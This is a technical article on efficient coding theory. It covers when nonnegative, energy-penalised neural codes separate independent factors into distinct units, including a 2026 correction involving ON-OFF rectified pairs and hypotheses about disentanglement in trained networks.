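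*Convex Efficient Coding* proves that the optimal autoencoder recovers the factors if and only if they meet this condition. Recovery means that each unit follows at most one factor and every factor has at least one unit. The sufficiently scattered condition for NMF is not necessary, and it uses a fixed cone, whereas the new condition uses an ellipse that depends on the overlaps in A and the covariances of the factors. The paper's result applies only to this autoencoder, with its particular penalties on activities and weights, not to semi-NMF in general.

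The proof relies on convexity. A convex problem has no local optimum that is worse than the best solution, so checking small changes is enough. The set of good codes is not convex. If we swap two units in a code, the result is equally good, but averaging the two versions makes both units identical and loses information. The proof avoids this problem by working with the similarity matrix ZᵀZ, where Z has one column of activities per data point. Swapping units leaves this matrix unchanged. The argument then has four steps:

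1. Write the energy cost, the weight penalties and the constraints in terms of the similarity matrix. The resulting problem is convex.
2. Find the cheapest code that gives each factor its own unit.
3. Add a new unit with tiny weights w. The loss changes in proportion to (min w·s)² − wᵀFw. If the hull encloses the ellipse, this is never negative, so the code with separate units is a local optimum and therefore the best solution.
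4. Any other optimal code must be a rotation or reflection of this one, apart from its biases, and must have the same total squared bias. If the ellipse and the hull touch only in the permitted places, a rotation that mixes factors needs larger biases, so only reorderings remain.

A second version of the theorem allows imperfect reconstruction. The condition has the same form, but D has no simple formula and has to be computed numerically. The ellipse now depends on how strongly the loss penalises activities and weights relative to reconstruction errors. In one example, the same dataset gave separate units with weak penalties and mixed units with strong ones.

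### When every optimal network has the same units

Neuroscientists often study a cell through its tuning curve, which shows how its activity varies with a variable such as the animal's position. This approach makes most sense if the tuning curves follow from what the network does. If one could rotate the whole code without affecting performance, the curves of individual cells would be partly accidental.

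*Convex Efficient Coding* examines when nonnegativity rules out such rotations. It starts from an optimal code Z and assumes that all optimal codes have the same similarity matrix, which is true when the problem is strictly convex. Any other optimal code with the same number of units is then OZ, where O is a rotation or reflection and OZ has no negative activities.

The theorem again uses an ellipse, now centred on the mean activities of the units. Its matrix F can be any positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are the squared means, so the ellipse reaches down to exactly zero for each unit. If the hull of the activities encloses at least one such ellipse, and touches it only in the permitted places, O can only reorder the units, so every optimal network of that size has the same set of tuning curves.

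If two activities fill the square between 0 and 1, for example, both have mean ½. A circle of radius ½ around the centre fits inside the square, so the tuning curves are unique. Plumbley's theorem gives the same result for independent factors, and the new theorem replaces independence with a condition on the shape of the data.

The theorem requires each unit to have zero activity for some inputs, since the hull must reach zero along every axis. *Convex Efficient Coding* illustrates this with two model place cells, each most active at a different point along a line. Their response curves are unique if they are far enough apart, but if they overlap too much, a rotation gives two different curves with the same similarities and no negative activities.

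The same analysis may explain why grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in one module share a lattice, shifted to different positions, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. *Convex Efficient Coding* tested two hypothetical cells from different modules. Their tuning curves were unique unless one lattice's frequency was close to an integer multiple of the other's, in which case a computer search found a mixed pair that worked equally well. This agrees with the results for pairs of waves. The explanation therefore assumes that the brain uses lattices whose frequencies are not integer multiples of each other. In earlier models, such lattices represented space most efficiently.

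The condition for unique tuning curves is sufficient, but *Convex Efficient Coding* only conjectures that it is also necessary. Checking conditions of this kind is often NP-hard. Convexity does not make the best code quick to find either, because deciding whether a matrix contains the similarities of some nonnegative code is NP-hard. Most of the convex problems also need at least as many units as data points, but the theorem on recovering factors needs only one more unit than there are factors.

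The exact conditions for separate units apply when each factor is a single number and the energy cost is based on squared activity. Dorrell and colleagues proved that range independence is still sufficient for separate units when factors have several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, and when the cost is based on any power of activity above 1. If the cost is proportional to activity itself, their proof does not rule out equally good mixed codes. Both papers' theorems about factors assume that activity is a linear function of the factors, which excludes ON-OFF pairs.

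## Rectified pairs and the corrected theorem, 2026

Theorem 2 in the 2022 paper by Whittington and colleagues predicts separate units for independent factors, and it did not originally assume that the code is linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and on 20 October 2026 Whittington and colleagues posted a corrected version of the paper. It includes a counterexample in which a code made of ON-OFF pairs uses half as much energy as the best linear code, although every unit mixes two factors.

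### The missing part of the code

The network in Theorem 2 must reconstruct its data from the activities z through a linear readout, x = Wz + bₓ. The published proof solved this equation for z as if it had only one solution. It has many when there are more units than factors, because some changes in activity cancel in the readout.

The formula in the published proof can give negative activities, even for a single pair of units. Suppose the readout recovers a signed variable t, between −1 and 1, by subtracting the second activity from the first. The formula then gives the activities t/2 and −t/2, one of which is negative unless t is zero. Adding the same amount to both activities leaves their difference unchanged, so the network can add enough to make both nonnegative.

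A linear code can add a constant to keep its activities nonnegative. The constant must be at least ½ to cover the most extreme value of t, and adding ½ gives the activities (1 + t)/2 and (1 − t)/2. If the added amount can depend on the input, adding |t|/2 gives the ON-OFF pair max(0, t) and max(0, −t). When t is 0.2, the linear code has activities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the pair has 0.2 and 0. If t is spread evenly over its range, the average energy is 2/3 for the linear code and 1/3 for the pair.

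The corrected theorem excludes such pairs by assuming a linear code. It also lets activities equal zero, whereas the published version required them to be positive. Whittington and colleagues' separate theorem about categories did not need the linearity assumption, because any code for categories is a linear function of a list with a 1 for the category that is present and 0 for all the others.

### Two factors and four units

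The counterexample has two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each uniform between −1 and 1. The network has four units and must reconstruct four measurements, each of which is half the sum or half the difference of the factors, with either sign. First rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2

v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

The four units carry the positive and negative halves of u and v. Subtracting within each pair recovers u and v, and a rotation then gives the measurements exactly. The squared readout weights add up to 4.

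All four units depend on both factors. Only one unit of each pair is active at any moment, so the squared activities sum to u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂² and averages 2/3. For linear codes with the same total of squared readout weights, the corrected theorem gives a minimum of 4/3.

Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with these readout weights can use less than 2/3, however it depends on the factors. The proof compares each input with its mirror image, in which both factors have the opposite sign:

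1. The readout must turn the codes z(e) and z(−e) into opposite outputs, so the difference between the two codes has to carry 2e.
2. If the squared readout weights add up to 4, this difference must have an average squared length of at least 4/3.
3. The squared length of the difference is ‖z(e)‖² + ‖z(−e)‖² minus twice the inner product of the two codes. Nonnegative codes have a nonnegative inner product, so the two energies add up to at least the squared length.
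4. Inputs and their mirror images are equally common, so each has the same average energy, which must be at least 2/3.

A code reaches this minimum only if no unit is active for both an input and its mirror image. A linear code cannot meet this condition, because its biases keep the units active even when both factors are near zero.

### Every rotation has the same energy

The corrigendum calculates the energy for a rotation of 45 degrees, but its formulas give the answer for any angle. A rotation preserves the sum of squares, and the energy of the pairs is that sum, so it is 2/3 at every angle. The readout weights do not change in size either. At an angle of zero, the pairs carry the positive and negative halves of e₁ and e₂, and each unit depends on one factor. By this calculation, the disentangled pairs and the mixed pairs both reach the minimum.

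| Code | Activities when e₁ = 0.6 and e₂ = −0.2 | Average energy | Factors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear code | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 4/3 | one |
| Pairs for the rotated variables | 0.28, 0, 0.57, 0 | 2/3 | two |
| Pairs for the original factors | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2 | 2/3 | one |

For linear codes with the same readout weights, rotating by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees gives an energy of 4/3 + sin 2θ, so any mixing raises the energy. For rectified pairs, the energy does not depend on θ. In the counterexample, minimising energy therefore favours neither separating nor mixing the factors, and a network could end up with either kind of pair.

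Nonnegativity is still the reason for the pairs, but it no longer selects the factor axes. In the linear theory, a mixed unit needs a large bias because independent factors can reach their extremes together. Rectified pairs have no biases, so their energy does not depend on how often the extremes coincide.

The proof of the minimum requires the factors to be symmetric about zero and uncorrelated, with equal variances, but they don't have to be uniform. For one-sided factors, pairs may not be the best code.

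### When one channel is enough

ON-OFF pairs are common in the retina, where some cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases. Many other neurons encode a variable in one direction only. In 2015, Sterling and Laughlin conjectured that the choice between these two schemes depends on sparsity, and *Convex Efficient Coding* derives a threshold that supports their conjecture.

The model encodes a single variable s. Each unit's activity can be any nonnegative function of s, but a linear readout with an offset must recover s exactly. The best code minimises the average squared activity plus λ times the squared readout weights. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that, however many units there are, each unit in the best code is a scaled copy of one of at most two response shapes. ON units are active in proportion to how far s is above some value b, and OFF units in proportion to how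 far s is below it.

For a nonnegative variable that is sometimes exactly zero, we can find out when the OFF unit is worth having by starting with one ON unit and adding a weak OFF unit:

1. With only an ON unit, the best balance between activity and readout weights gives a total cost of 2√(λ⟨s²⟩), where the angle brackets denote an average.
2. Raise b slightly above zero, so that the ON unit is less active. Its cost falls by about 2√λ · b⟨s⟩/√⟨s²⟩.
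3. The OFF unit now has to be active when s is zero, so that the readout can tell zero from b. This costs 2√λ · b√P(s = 0), where P(s = 0) is the probability that s is zero.

The extra unit is not worth having if its cost exceeds the saving. Cancelling the common terms and squaring gives the condition for a single channel:

P(s = 0) > ⟨s⟩² / ⟨s²⟩

In simulations, *Convex Efficient Coding* made a variable sparser by adding more zeros. The range covered by the OFF units shrank, and these units disappeared at the predicted threshold.

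For example, let s be zero with probability p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Its average is (1 − p)/2 and its average square is (1 − p)/3, so the right-hand side is ¾(1 − p). The best code has a single channel when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The right-hand side is 0.53 when p is 0.3, so two channels are better, and 0.3 when p is 0.6, so one channel is enough.

A variable can therefore be nonnegative and still need two channels. If s is never exactly zero and is uniform between 0 and 1, the best code splits it at 0.5, and the total cost is 29 per cent lower than with one channel. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes the OFF channel as redundant for nonnegative inputs such as raw pixels, but that conclusion applies to rectification at zero, whereas *Convex Efficient Coding* can put the split anywhere.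 The two papers agree about signals that are symmetric around zero, for which the spike-encoding paper reports that splitting can double the information per spike about the signal's value.

### Why trained networks might still separate factors

These results do not affect Whittington and colleagues' simplest experiments, because those networks were linear and could not form rectified pairs. Their deep ReLU networks could have formed such pairs, but the units still separated the factors. Dorrell and colleagues found the same in nonlinear networks. Several explanations are possible, and no published experiment distinguishes between them.

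It is also unclear whether these networks used pairs. Unrotated pairs are disentangled, so a high modularity score is consistent with either pairs or a linear code. Dorrell and colleagues found that removing corners from the data caused more mixing than adding correlation did, which is indirect evidence against pairs. A linear code with biases explains this result, whereas the energy of rectified pairs does not depend especially on the corners. This suggests that the networks' units relied at least partly on biases.

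#### Sparse, one-sided factors

If factors are nonnegative and usually zero, each needs only one channel, and mixing them once again raises the loss. We can calculate the increase with the formulas in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Take two independent factors that are zero 90 per cent of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a sum, which is nonnegative and still needs one channel, and a difference, which can have either sign and needs two. The total loss is about 20 per cent higher than with one unit per factor.

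Sparsity has this effect only if the factors are one-sided. A factor that is usually zero but otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative is symmetric, so rotating its pairs would still not change their energy.

This explanation could apply to features that are either present or absent, such as an object in a photograph, but it cannot account for the experiments that most need explaining. Whittington and colleagues' deep networks had six factors uniform between 0 and 1, and Dorrell and colleagues' autoencoder had three factors with 21 evenly spaced values each. These factors are dense, and by the threshold formula, two channels would encode each of them more efficiently.

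#### No spare units

An ON-OFF pair uses two units. If a network has exactly as many units as factors, an exact readout cannot cancel any change in activity, so the code must be linear. Theorem 2 then holds without the added assumption.

Zhou and Klindt's theorem on single-factor units also assumes exactly as many units as factors. With spare units, their more general result allows the code to contain a nonlinear part that does not affect the predictions. This restriction on the number of units matters even though their factors are nonnegative. An exponential variable is often close to zero but almost never exactly zero, and its ⟨s⟩²/⟨s²⟩ is ½. The threshold formula therefore favours two channels for it whenever there is a spare unit, at least when a linear readout has to recover the variable itself.

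Most of the other experiments had plenty of units, so a shortage of units can't explain the separation. Dorrell and colleagues' autoencoder had exactly enough for one pair per factor. Whittington and colleagues' nonlinear autoencoder had too few, with ten units for six factors, but up to four of the factors could still have had pairs.

#### The cost of the input weights

In the counterexample, the penalty covers only activity and readout weights, not the input weights that compute the code. Real networks are usually trained with a penalty on the input weights too, so rotations that tie in the counterexample may no longer have equal total penalties.

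The "what" and "where" task is simple enough to check. Each image has one lit pixel, and each pixel has its own weight to each hidden unit. These weights only have to supply the unit's variation around its bias, which was not penalised. The smallest possible penalty on them is therefore proportional to the total variance of the units. For two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, with squared readout weights of 4, the total variances are:

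| Code | Energy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one factor per unit | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Pairs for the original factors | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Pairs rotated by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 0.44 |

By this calculation, the input penalty is lower for unrotated pairs than for rotated ones, and lowest for the linear code. If the input penalty is strong enough compared with the energy penalty, the linear code has the lowest total penalty of the three, and the usual bias argument applies to it. This would fit the strong effect of removing corners. But the calculation covers one unusually simple kind of input, and other inputs could favour different codes.

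#### Training dynamics

Gradient descent may reach separated codes more easily than mixed ones that are equally good. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for clustered data. Each input belongs to one of K clusters, and the correct output depends on a different direction in the data for each cluster. The network has a single layer of ReLU units, very small initial weights, and no penalty on activity in its loss.

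At first the network's output is close to zero, so the units hardly influence one another. Each unit turns towards a direction in which its activity correlates more strongly with the target, positively or negatively. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that a direction is stable only if it involves a single cluster. Almost every unit therefore specialises in one cluster early in training, and chance determines which one.

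They then trained networks with 4,096 hidden units. With 25 clusters, about 16 per cent of the active ReLU units had weights closely aligned with one cluster. With 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, the figure was 22 per cent. With randomly oriented weights, almost no units were this closely aligned. About two thirds of the aligned units in the first experiment, and nearly all in the second, responded mainly to their own cluster.

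Dorrell and colleagues also started training from small weights, which makes the comparison plausible. But only one cluster is present at a time, so clusters resemble categories more than factors that vary together. The effect also does not seem to require nonnegativity. With GELU, a smooth activation function that can be slightly negative, 78 per cent of the active units in the first experiment were aligned with one cluster, although far fewer units were active.

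Training can also favour mixing. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analysed how ReLU networks learn by showing that they are equivalent to linear networks whose pathways switch on and off. In tasks resembling multitask learning, the networks favoured codes highly structured and reusable between contexts, but not strictly disentangled. Jarvis and colleagues attribute this to faster learning when contexts share units, and found that the effect was stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers.

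To test these explanations, one could start a network with rotated pairs that already solve the task and continue training it with the usual penalties. If only the early stages of training separate the factors, the pairs should stay mixed. If the input weights matter, the units should gradually move towards single factors, even though the pairs' energy is the same at every angle.
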